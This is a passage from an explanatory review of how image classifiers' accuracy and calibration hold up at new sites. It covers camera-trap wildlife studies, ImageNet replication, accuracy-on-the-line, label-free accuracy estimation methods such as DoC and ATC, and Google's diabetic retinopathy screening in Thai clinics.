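The validation macro-F1 is an average over all 28 classes. Only the exact class counts as correct, and the validation images include no empty frames. The outside macro-F1 is an average over the 14 species in the MammalWeb set, and coarser names also count as correct. False alarms on the 2,857 empty frames lower the outside score by reducing the precision for species such as cat. Under the strict rule, which is closer to the one used for validation, the outside macro-F1 is 0.778.

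The difference between 0.850 and 0.778 comes entirely from three pictures of red squirrels, all from one sequence. Version 1.2 labelled all three as grey squirrels, so the red squirrel's F1 is 1 under the like-for-like rule and 0 under the strict one. Macro-F1 weights the 14 species equally, so this changes it by about 0.07. Muntjac, a small deer, also has only three pictures, and its F1 is 0 under both rules. The other 12 species average 0.908 under either rule.

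This leaves a gap of 0.05 between validation and outside pictures, but the validation pictures cover 28 classes and the outside pictures only 12. To isolate the effect of the new sites, Fergus would have to score the same 12 species on validation pictures and include empty frames there too.

The three red squirrels matter because researchers are developing feeders that give contraceptives to the invasive grey squirrel but must keep out the protected red one. On held-out crops from the training sites, version 1.2 had an F1 of 0.99 for both species. Three pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a good reason not to rely on that score at a new site.

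### Thresholds chosen on validation pictures

Fergus also checked whether tuning the thresholds would improve the outside results. Using the validation pictures, he raised the detector threshold from the default 0.25 to 0.50 and set a species confidence threshold of 0.30, below which the system answers "undefined". On the MammalWeb pictures, these settings barely changed like-for-like accuracy, from 0.888 to 0.889, and reduced macro-F1 from 0.850 to 0.837.

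The stricter settings produced fewer false alarms on empty frames, and the F1 for cats rose from 0.763 to 0.837. But they also rejected real animals, and average recall fell from 0.866 to 0.813. A single picture could account for the small fall in macro-F1, since missing one of the three red squirrels would lower it by 0.014.

The validation set was little help in choosing the confidence threshold. Its macro-F1 was 0.958 at every tested threshold from 0 to 0.50, so choosing 0.30 made almost no difference there. The set also had no empty frames, so it could not be used to measure the benefit of rejecting false detections in pictures with no animal. A validation set for choosing thresholds should therefore include empty frames, preferably from cameras outside the training set.

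### Calibration in the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal

Fergus did not measure calibration. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Being confident in confidence scores* for five networks trained on DeepFaune's pictures, most of them from France. The study's 2023 preprint, *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the satellite study of the same name), describes the experiments in detail.

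The networks were ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 (both convolutional), the transformers ViT and Swin V2, and MobileNetV3, which is small enough to run inside a camera. The researchers trained them on 368,786 cropped images in 22 classes. For each species, the validation pictures came from different partner organisations than the training pictures, which made it harder for a network to succeed by learning the background.

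The three test sets came from separate projects and contained 100,266 pictures from a reserve in the French Pyrenees, 8,106 from a national park in the French Alps and 99,750 from a national park in Portugal. More accurate networks generally had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). On the Portuguese pictures, the ECE, calculated with 20 bins, was 2.4% for ConvNeXt, 5.0% for Swin V2 and 34.3% for MobileNetV3. A small network such as MobileNetV3 may save power in the camera, but its confidence scores may be too unreliable to use without correction.

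ConvNeXt's result shows that a classifier can be well calibrated at sites outside its training set. But these ECE figures are all for outside sites, so they do not show how much calibration the networks lost compared with familiar sites.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE for every network. The networks were usually overconfident, since their best temperature was above 1. For ConvNeXt and the two transformers, the best temperature was similar in all three places. A single temperature per network reduced ECE by 38% on average.

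That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each temperature to minimise average ECE on the same three test sets. A stricter test would fit the temperature on two of the places and measure ECE on the third. Still, the similar temperatures support their advice to fit a single temperature on a labelled set from outside the training data and reuse it at later sites. Li and Hoiem also recommended a calibration set from a different source. Each newly trained network needs its temperature fitted again.

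### Combining the pictures in a sequence

Ecologists usually want one answer for each visit by an animal, not one for each picture. Dussert and colleagues treated pictures as one sequence if the same camera took them within ten seconds of each other, and compared four ways of combining the results. Let $z_i$ be the list of raw scores for picture $i$ in a sequence of $S$ pictures. The first two methods are

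$$p_{\text{average score}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\text{softmax}(z_i), \qquad p_{\text{average logit}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} z_i\right)$$

The first method averages the probabilities, and the second averages the raw scores before softmax. The other two keep the probabilities from a single picture, either the one with the highest confidence or the one with the highest raw score.

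Suppose a classifier chooses between fox and dog for three pictures of a fox. In two clear pictures, the raw score for fox is 4 higher than the score for dog, which gives a confidence of 0.98. In a blurred third picture, the score for fox is 0.5 lower than the score for dog, so the probability of fox is 0.38. Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.78. Averaging the raw scores gives fox a lead of 2.5 and a confidence of 0.92, because the two clear pictures count for more. Keeping only the most confident picture gives 0.98.

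Both averaging methods improved accuracy, by up to 10 percentage points for MobileNetV3 in Portugal. Averaging the probabilities was slightly more accurate, but it had the worst calibration of the four methods because it made the networks underconfident, for the same reason as in ensembles. Using only the picture with the most confident prediction made the networks overconfident.

Averaging the raw scores gave the best calibration, with an average ECE of 1.2% in the tests that combined these methods with temperature scaling. Its best temperature was already close to 1. Dussert and colleagues explain that this method lowers confidence slightly relative to accuracy, which offsets the networks' overconfidence. An underconfident network might therefore not benefit in the same way. No averaging method helps if the same mistake affects every picture, such as a detector mistaking a tree stump for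 an animal each time.

### The same camera months later

A site can become unfamiliar even if the camera never moves. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 cameras from 17 collections, each with at least six months of pictures. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days and tested classifiers on each period in turn.

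The researchers began with BioCLIP 2, which matches pictures with species names much as CLIP matches them with descriptions. For each camera, they gave the model the list of species known to occur there. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but 50% to 80% at another 162. The study kept only pictures with a clearly detected animal and a single species, so raw pictures would be harder.

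BioCLIP 2's average confidence at a camera was a poor guide to its accuracy there. The two were only moderately correlated, and many cameras did not fit the pattern. An ecologist with unlabelled pictures from a new site therefore cannot tell from average confidence whether the classifier works there, but could check by labelling a random sample of the pictures.

Training a classifier on a camera's own earlier pictures can lower its accuracy on later ones. On 20 cameras chosen to cover a range of difficulty, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% accuracy without further training. After ordinary fine-tuning on all the earlier labelled pictures from each camera, its accuracy on the next period averaged 53.2%, and it fell at all 20 cameras. Accuracy rose to 82.2% when the researchers used a loss that compensates for rare species and trained only a small set of added weights. It reached 90.4% when they trained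 this way on labelled pictures from every period, including later ones.

One cause is imbalance between species. At an average camera, the two most common species made up about 71% of the pictures, while the two rarest had only about 49 pictures between them. The other cause is change over time in the animals, vegetation and light. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in species by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share from one period to the next, then averaging over periods. If a camera records 90% deer and 10% foxes in one month and equal numbers of each in the next, the change is 0.8. One of their example cameras averaged 0.77 and another 0.12.

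Such changes can spoil calibration even if every species looks the same as before, as can happen when a disease becomes rarer among a clinic's patients. The study also tests a method called "logit calibration", which raises the scores of rare or absent species to correct the classifier's answers but does not make its confidence match its accuracy.

### Wrong training labels and ecological estimates

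An ecologist may not need every image to be classified correctly. In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) examined how errors affect three common estimates. Species richness is the number of species recorded at a site. Occupancy is the probability that a species uses a site, allowing for visits the camera missed. An activity pattern shows what times of day a species is active.

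The researchers used 82,300 labelled pictures from Kenya and 40,308 from Nepal. They deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training pictures, mostly by swapping the labels of species that users of the nature-recording site iNaturalist often confuse. They accepted only answers with at least 0.70 confidence and compared the resulting estimates with those from expert labels. The training and test pictures came from the same cameras at different times, so the experiment does not show what would happen at new sites.

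Estimates of species richness stayed close to the experts' when up to 10% of the training labels were wrong, but were too low when more were wrong. Bevan and colleagues explain that wrong labels reduce the network's confidence, so more answers fall below the threshold and rare species disappear from the results.

As a rough calculation, suppose a network learns probabilities that match its training labels. An animal it would identify with 0.80 confidence if all the labels were correct gets about 0.72 when 10% of them are wrong and about 0.64 when 20% are. The network may still name the right species in both cases, but a threshold of 0.70 rejects the second answer. A threshold chosen for one network can therefore be too strict for another trained on worse labels.

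One correct detection is enough to record a species at a site, so estimates of species richness can be accurate even when many pictures are missed. Activity patterns need detections throughout the day and night, and they were more closely related to classification accuracy. With up to 10% of labels wrong, the overlap with the experts' patterns was between 0.8 and 1 for most species, where 1 is a perfect match. When the patterns were wrong, they mainly showed too much daytime activity. The comparison leaves out species with fewer than 20 detections, so it misses some of the worst failures.

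Occupancy results depended on the species. In Kenya, the networks' results consistently showed that zebras and elephants were more likely to use sites far from human settlements, even when 10% of the labels were wrong. Results for Grant's gazelle were unreliable, probably because the networks confused it with the much more common Thomson's gazelle. In Nepal, none of the networks reproduced the experts' result for the nilgai, an antelope with only 185 training pictures.

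Agreement with a known ecological result is not enough to validate a classifier, because errors can produce the same result. Experts found that sambar deer in Nepal were more common inside the national park. The standard network missed this pattern, but some networks with poorer training data reproduced it because they labelled other species as sambar.

### A chat model on photographs of Colombian species

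Small conservation groups may also ask a general chat model to identify their pictures. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes a camera-trap picture from a Colombian reserve. ChatGPT suggested a relative of the raccoon that lives only from Mexico to Panama, although the user had said the picture came from Colombia. An expert identified the animal as an opossum.

The study's main experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 iNaturalist photographs rather than camera-trap pictures. The photographs showed animals that occur in Colombia, with 2,000 each of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fishes. Paez Salamanca repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and his code defaults to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. He reports only that these models showed similar patterns, so the figures apply to GPT-5.2 alone.

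GPT-5.2 named the exact species in 9.5% of the photographs. Its accuracy was 18.9% for reptiles, 17.2% for mammals, 4.5% for birds, 4.0% for fishes and 2.6% for amphibians. The sampling method gave rare species much more weight than they would have in the field, and the instructions required a species name even when the model was unsure. These figures therefore do not estimate its accuracy on an ordinary set of wildlife pictures.

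The model also rated its confidence as high, medium or low. It chose "medium" for 8,357 photographs, "low" for 1,489 and "high" for only 154. Only 948 of all its answers were right, so at most 11% of the "medium" answers were right. A user would probably expect medium confidence to mean higher accuracy than that. The model also gave this rating to 84% of its answers, so it does little to show which ones to check.

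Accuracy was higher for species with more photographs on iNaturalist, which is plausible, but the study's estimates for poorly photographed species are doubtful. It estimates 41% accuracy for a mammal species with fewer photographs than 90% of the others. If accuracy rises with the number of photographs, it should be higher than 41% for most mammal species, yet only 17.2% of all mammal answers were correct. The study gave confident answers more weight when fitting its curves, but that weighting could raise overall mammal accuracy to 23% at most.

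## How well benchmark scores predict accuracy on newly collected images

People often choose a classifier before they have labelled any images from the place where they will use it, so they have to rely on its score on a benchmark, a public test set that many research groups share. They might use benchmark scores to predict which of several classifiers will do best on the new images, or how accurate that classifier will be there. Accuracy is harder to predict than ranking. If every classifier's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower at a new site, the best one on the benchmark is still the best at the site, but a user who expected 90% accuracy gets 70%.

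### A second ImageNet test set made in the same way

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested how well classifiers keep their scores on new pictures collected in almost the same way as the originals. The researchers built a new test set, ImageNetV2, which Minderer and colleagues later used to measure calibration. Its pictures came from Flickr, as ImageNet's had, and from about the same years. Paid workers looked at 48 candidates at a time and selected those that showed a given class, whatever else was in the picture. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Workers also judged pictures from the original validation set, so the researchers could choose new ones with a similar spread of selection frequencies.

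Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. In per cent, the new accuracy of a classifier was close to

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

so each point gained on the old pictures was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones.

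Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, since accuracy measured on 10,000 images is uncertain by only about one percentage point. The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did, which is evidence against overuse of the old test set as the cause. Researchers had compared designs on the same validation images for years, and if the newest classifiers had owed part of their scores to those particular images, they should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues note that this does not rule out overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy on new images by the same amount.

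They think the new pictures were simply harder, and they tested this by choosing two more sets from the same candidates.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

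The choice of pictures changed accuracy by 14 points, even though all the pictures in the three sets came from one website and the researchers had checked their labels. Among the study's convolutional networks that were more accurate than AlexNet, the gap between the most and least accurate was about the same size.

Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one new set even though its selection frequency was slightly higher than the original validation set's 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace most of the drop to a bias in matching the new images to the original ones by selection frequency. A frequency based on about ten workers is a rough measurement. If the candidates include more poor pictures than the original set does, a candidate that seven out of ten workers selected is more likely than an original image with the same score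 to be a poor picture that scored well by chance. Matching the measured frequencies therefore produces a harder set. In their analysis, remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 suggests that a small, unnoticed change in how people select pictures can change a score by ten points. It is poor evidence that classifiers are less accurate on new pictures of equal difficulty.

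### A straight line between familiar and shifted accuracy

ObjectNet's pictures differ much more from ImageNet's. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, from set angles, in set positions and in different rooms, so a chair might be lying on its side in a kitchen. On the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that match ImageNet classes, classifiers were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. Their ranking still stayed fairly similar. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier study found a linear relation between accuracy on the two datasets.

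Miller and colleagues looked for such relations much more widely, using more than 3,000 trained models that ranged from old methods, such as nearest neighbours, to transformers. They trained each model on one dataset, tested it on familiar and on shifted images, and plotted the two accuracies as one point.

They first stretched both axes with the probit transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages has to bend near the top, whereas probit values have no upper limit. On this scale, the relation is

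$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shifted}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}}) + v$$

with one slope $u$ and one intercept $v$ for each pair of test sets. The table shows how well such a line fits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
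| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife pictures (iWildCam), pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife pictures (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

The satellite and wildlife tasks belong to WILDS, a collection of benchmarks built around shifts that occur in real applications, such as a move to a later year, another hospital or a new camera. WILDS also includes the tissue slides that Roschewitz and colleagues used. Where models' scores lay close to the line, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more training images of the same kind only moved it along the line.

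Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty, and that difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A classifier with skill $s$ gets a picture of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over all the pictures gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(a) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

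A second test set has a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but each classifier's skill $s$ stays the same. Probit accuracy on each test set is therefore linear in $s$, so probit accuracy on one set is a linear function of probit accuracy on the other.

Suppose both sets have a variance of 1 and the second is harder by 0.5. The line then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.35. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the first set gets 82% on the second, and one with 70% gets 57%. The better classifier loses 8 points and the weaker one 13, the same pattern as in the ImageNet results. Recht and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration, but it shows that a precise line requires roughly the same pictures to be hard for all the classifiers.

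The slope and intercept of the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on new images differ from one shift to the next. Finding them normally means labelling images from the new site and testing several classifiers on them. Until then, a benchmark score can help in choosing a classifier but can't be used to predict how accurate it will be there.

### Shifts where the better classifier may do worse

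On the WILDS tissue slides, benchmark scores are little help in choosing a classifier for a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Randomly altering the training images, for example their colours, reduced but did not eliminate it.

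Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relation between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the altered ones. Miller and colleagues showed, in a mathematical model of two classes, that the relation is linear if the shift increases the variation in the images by the same factor in every direction. Ordinary noise treats each pixel independently, so it adds relatively more variation in directions where photographs vary little, such as fine speckle. Classifiers that rely on such detail lose more accuracy than others. When the researchers tested this explanation by using noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

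The line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on new images can differ between models with different pretraining. On the wildlife pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, perhaps because they had learned from ImageNet to recognise objects from more viewpoints. On the satellite images, all taken from directly overhead, both groups followed the same line. ImageNet classifiers that had never trained on CIFAR-10 also lost less accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10.2 test set than the main line predicts. Comparing benchmark scores is therefore safer among models with similar pretraining.

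Benchmark scores can also stop predicting accuracy on new images when training labels are wrong. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class, can be enough to break or reverse the relation between the two. To fit a mislabelled picture of a fox, a network must use a detail that distinguishes it from other fox pictures, such as a bright leaf in one corner. The more closely the network fits the training set, the more of these details it uses. They may do little harm on familiar images, where the best-fitting network can still score highest. At a new site, the details change and can push the network towards wrong answers.

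Sanyal and colleagues prove that linear classifiers have a minimum error on shifted images under specific conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. Deep networks are more complicated, so the proof does not show how often the reversal happens in practice. But it is a reason to be careful with lines measured on well-checked collections when a classifier's training labels came from hurried volunteers or from a program that reads medical reports.

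### Whether benchmarks with a precise line are the right ones

Researchers often read these lines as good news, suggesting that networks don't rely heavily on spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps on familiar images but not elsewhere, such as grass behind cows. If networks relied heavily on such patterns, some of the highest scorers would probably do badly on shifted images. On many benchmarks they don't, and ordinary training often beats methods designed to ignore such patterns.

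Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are flawed. If the new images also show cows on grass, a network that relies on grass to recognise cows does well on both sets, and its two scores rise together along a line because the shift never made the shortcut harmful. On this view, a benchmark with a precise line cannot test whether a method is robust to spurious correlations. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

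The disagreement is about how often shortcuts become harmful in real use, which differs between users. A benchmark of cows in other pastures is a fair test for a farmer with another pasture, but a bad one for someone photographing cows on a beach.

Average accuracy over a whole test set can also hide failures on pictures where a shortcut, such as relying on the background, doesn't work. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new pictures have unusual backgrounds. Classifier B could score higher than classifier A on the benchmark and on the new pictures overall, but still score lower on those 300.

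| Classifier | 700 ordinary backgrounds | 300 unusual backgrounds | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 74.0% |
| B | 88% | 50% | 76.6% |

A is the better choice for a user whose cameras mostly record unusual backgrounds. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method called OODSelect to look for groups like this in widely used benchmarks. They found sets of shifted images on which the models that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate. Some of these sets contained more than half of the benchmark's shifted images.

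Anyone who searches a test set for pictures on which good models do badly will almost always find some, including pictures with wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues, for example, found that the ranking of classifiers nearly reversed on the relabelled ImageNet images. Such pictures are more worrying if they share visible content that could be common at a new site. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent, which suggests that the pictures in them do. Without settling the debate, an ecologist or a hospital can ask for accuracy on the kinds of image they expect to see most.

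### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Someone with unlabelled images from the new site can try to estimate the classifier's accuracy on them from its mean confidence. If the classifier is calibrated on those images, the two are equal, because confidence matches accuracy at every level. Otherwise they can differ, and mean confidence tends to be too high because shift usually makes classifiers overconfident. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that mean confidence was an unreliable estimate of accuracy, but that the change in mean confidence from familiar to new images was informative.

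That study's method, difference of confidences (DoC), has a simple version in three steps.

1. On labelled familiar images, measure the accuracy and the mean confidence.
2. On the new images, measure the mean confidence.
3. Subtract the fall in mean confidence from the familiar accuracy.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), counts images instead of averaging.

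1. On labelled familiar images, find the threshold at which the share of images with higher confidence equals the accuracy.
2. The estimated accuracy on the new images is the share of them above the same threshold.

Take ten familiar images, of which the classifier gets eight right, and ten new ones. Their confidences, from highest to lowest, are:

- familiar: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.88, 0.77, 0.73, 0.56
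- new: 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.90, 0.87, 0.81, 0.78, 0.66, 0.60, 0.50

Mean confidence is 0.87 on the familiar images and 0.80 on the new ones. DoC subtracts this drop of 0.07 from the accuracy on the familiar images, 0.80, and so predicts an accuracy of 0.73 on the new ones. For ATC, eight of the ten familiar images and seven of the new ones are above a threshold of 0.75. Suppose the classifier actually gets six of the new images right.

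| Method | Estimated accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 80% | +20 points |
| DoC | 73% | +13 points |
| ATC | 70% | +10 points |

All three estimates are too high here. DoC is exact if the classifier is as overconfident on the new images as on the familiar ones. In the example, its overconfidence grew from 0.07 to 0.20, so DoC's estimate is 0.13 too high. If temperature scaling has already made mean confidence equal to accuracy on the familiar images, DoC's estimate is the same as the mean confidence on the new images.

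ATC estimates accuracy correctly only if there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, so that the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Choosing the threshold as described guarantees this balance on familiar images, but not on images from a new site. If two of the seven new images above the threshold are wrong and only one of the three below it is right, ATC estimates seven right answers out of ten when there are six.

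DoC is also weak when some classes are rare, because it applies the same correction to every answer and the common classes largely determine that correction. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) instead uses familiar images to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy for each predicted class, then subtracts the matching gap from the confidence of each new answer. Suppose "deer" answers are overconfident by 2 points and "badger" answers by 20. If 95% of the familiar answers are "deer" and the rest are "badger", the ordinary correction is about 3 points, which is far too small for "badger" answers. The drawback of separate corrections is that the gap for a rare class is estimated from few labelled images.

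Published formulas for these methods need checking before anyone programs them, because some are labelled as accuracy when they give error, or the reverse. Penso's text calls the result of its ATC formula accuracy, but the formula counts the images below the threshold, which gives the error rate. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes mean confidence as an estimate of error, when it is an estimate of accuracy.

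### Using agreement between classifiers

A user with several classifiers can also estimate accuracy on new images from how often the classifiers agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when classifiers' accuracies on familiar and new images lie on a line, the agreement between pairs of networks tends to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the user can estimate the slope and intercept before labelling any new images. The user plots each pair's agreement on new images against its agreement on familiar ones, fits a line on the probit scale, and enters the chosen classifier's accuracy on familiar images. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.45, for example, 90% accuracy on familiar images gives an estimate of 80% on new ones.

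This fails if accuracy does not lie on a line, as on the tissue slides. It also fails if the networks agree on wrong answers at the new site. According to *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), adapting the networks to the unlabelled new images first can make both lines fit more closely.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption about the shift

Suppose cameras in two valleys produce identical pictures, many showing a small deer in the dark that could be either of two species. Nearly all of these deer are roe deer in one valley and muntjac in the other. A classifier that labels them all "roe deer" is mostly right in the first valley and mostly wrong in the second, although its answers and confidences are the same in both. Any method that estimates accuracy from only the pictures, answers and confidences must give both valleys the same estimate,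 so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

Each method avoids this problem by assuming something about the shift. DoC assumes that the classifier's overconfidence stays the same, and ATC assumes that the share of images above its confidence threshold still equals its accuracy. The agreement method assumes that the line relating models' agreement on the original and new images matches the line relating their accuracy. Unlabelled images alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions, so the next best check is how often they hold on labelled datasets.

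*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of estimating accuracy, including DoC, ATC and agreement, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The datasets included ObjectNet, ImageNetV2, wildlife pictures from new cameras and tissue slides from another hospital. Most methods ranked performance well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies relied most often on corrupted images, so they probably made the methods look more dependable than they are. Yu and colleagues scored the methods mainly by whether their estimates rose and fell with true accuracy. This is a lenient test, because a method can pass it with estimates that are all wrong by the same ten points, so the failures on natural shifts are more serious.

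### Penso's temperature for a site without labels

An estimate of accuracy can also help correct confidence at a new site. Penso's method uses such an estimate, in place of the missing labels, to fit the temperature to the new images.

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled familiar images, and estimate its accuracy on the new ones.
2. Sort the familiar images by confidence, divide them into groups of equal size and measure the accuracy of each group.
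3. Multiply each group's accuracy by the ratio of the estimated new accuracy to the familiar accuracy.
4. Divide the new images into groups in the same way. Choose the temperature that brings the mean confidence of each group closest, on average, to the scaled accuracy of the matching familiar group.

Suppose accuracy is 80% on familiar images and an estimated 60% at the new site, a ratio of 0.75. If three groups have accuracies of 60%, 82% and 98% on familiar images, multiplying each by 0.75 gives targets of 45%, 61.5% and 73.5%.

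In most of his tests, Penso estimated the new accuracy with a regression instead of ATC. He made 50 altered copies of the familiar image set, for instance by blurring or cropping the images. The labels stay the same, so he could measure the accuracy on each copy, along with its statistical distance from the originals. He fitted a line to these 50 points and used it to convert the distance of the new images into an estimated accuracy. This assumes that a real change of source lowers accuracy as much as an artificial change of the same size. ODP-Bench gives reason to doubt this kind of assumption.

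Penso tested the method on networks trained on labelled images in one style and unlabelled images in another, such as photographs and clip art. The table gives the average adaptive ECE on the unlabelled style for one way of training the networks. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, and DomainNet is the larger collection that Roschewitz and colleagues also used.

| How the temperature was chosen | Office-Home | DomainNet |
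|---|---|---|
| No temperature | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| Labelled familiar images | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Familiar images weighted by likeness to the new ones (TransCal) | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Penso's method, estimated accuracy | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Penso's method, true accuracy | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Labelled new images | 2.8% | 1.2% |

The method roughly halved the calibration error that ordinary temperature scaling left on Office-Home, and reduced it by about a quarter on DomainNet. Penso calls his results almost as good as those obtained with labels from the new style, but his average errors are about three and seven times as high. Better estimates of accuracy would close only part of the gap, because the error was still 6% when the method used the true accuracy. The remaining error presumably arises because step 3 applies one ratio to every group. If a new style mainly causes errors among low-confidence images,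 their accuracy falls by more than the ratio implies, and the accuracy of high-confidence images falls by less.

TransCal, which was designed for this situation, did worse on DomainNet than no temperature scaling. It gives more weight to familiar images that look like the new ones, on the assumption that the classifier is about as accurate on both. On the one task Penso checked, the classifier was about as accurate on the familiar images most like the new ones as on the other familiar images, so weighting them more heavily could not reveal the drop in accuracy.

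Across four collections, the regression's accuracy estimates were off by 2.8 to 5.0 points on average, and ATC's by 3.4 to 5.1 points. Penso's method still performed much better than ordinary temperature scaling despite errors of this size, but they matter more to someone who needs the accuracy itself. A hospital that accepts at most 5% errors can't rely on an estimate of 96% accuracy that may be wrong by four points.

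### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

A classifier used in a clinic may reject some images without classifying them, and the accuracy results so far don't cover those images. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye damage in retinal photographs is a well-documented case, because researchers tested it first on stored images and then with patients in Thailand.

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, ran the system on 25,326 stored photographs from the Thai programme, all of them good enough to grade. The system found 97% of the cases that needed referral, with a specificity of 96%. The programme's human graders had found 74%, with a specificity of 98%.

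In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system's use in 11 clinics. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Many nurses had to take the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes.

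A refusal is safer than a confident wrong answer, but the accuracy figures exclude refusals. Suppose 1,000 patients have one photograph each, 100 of them have the disease, and the system refuses 21% of photographs whether or not the patient is ill. It then reads the photographs of 79 ill patients and, with a sensitivity of 97%, detects the disease in 77 of them. The 21 ill patients whose photographs it refused still need to see a specialist to be diagnosed, and 189 healthy people whose photographs it refused would be referred too.

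*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) later tested the system prospectively, on patients as they arrived for screening. It analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who read the photographs. The study referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

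The fall in sensitivity from 97% to 91.4% is an unreliable measure of the effect of moving to clinics, because the earlier figure also counts milder disease and the later one has a 95% interval of 87.1% to 95.0%. Tests on stored photographs had correctly suggested that the system could find more disease than the people already doing the work, but they could not have shown that it would reject so many of the photographs taken in clinics.

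## Which images people should check, and how many

In the Thai clinics, specialists had to examine the patients whose photographs the system refused to grade. Wildlife and museum projects often divide the work similarly, accepting the classifier's confident answers and having people label the rest. This review corrects errors only in the images people look at. A random audit of the accepted answers corrects very few errors, but it provides an estimate of how many the review has missed.

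### What a confidence threshold saves

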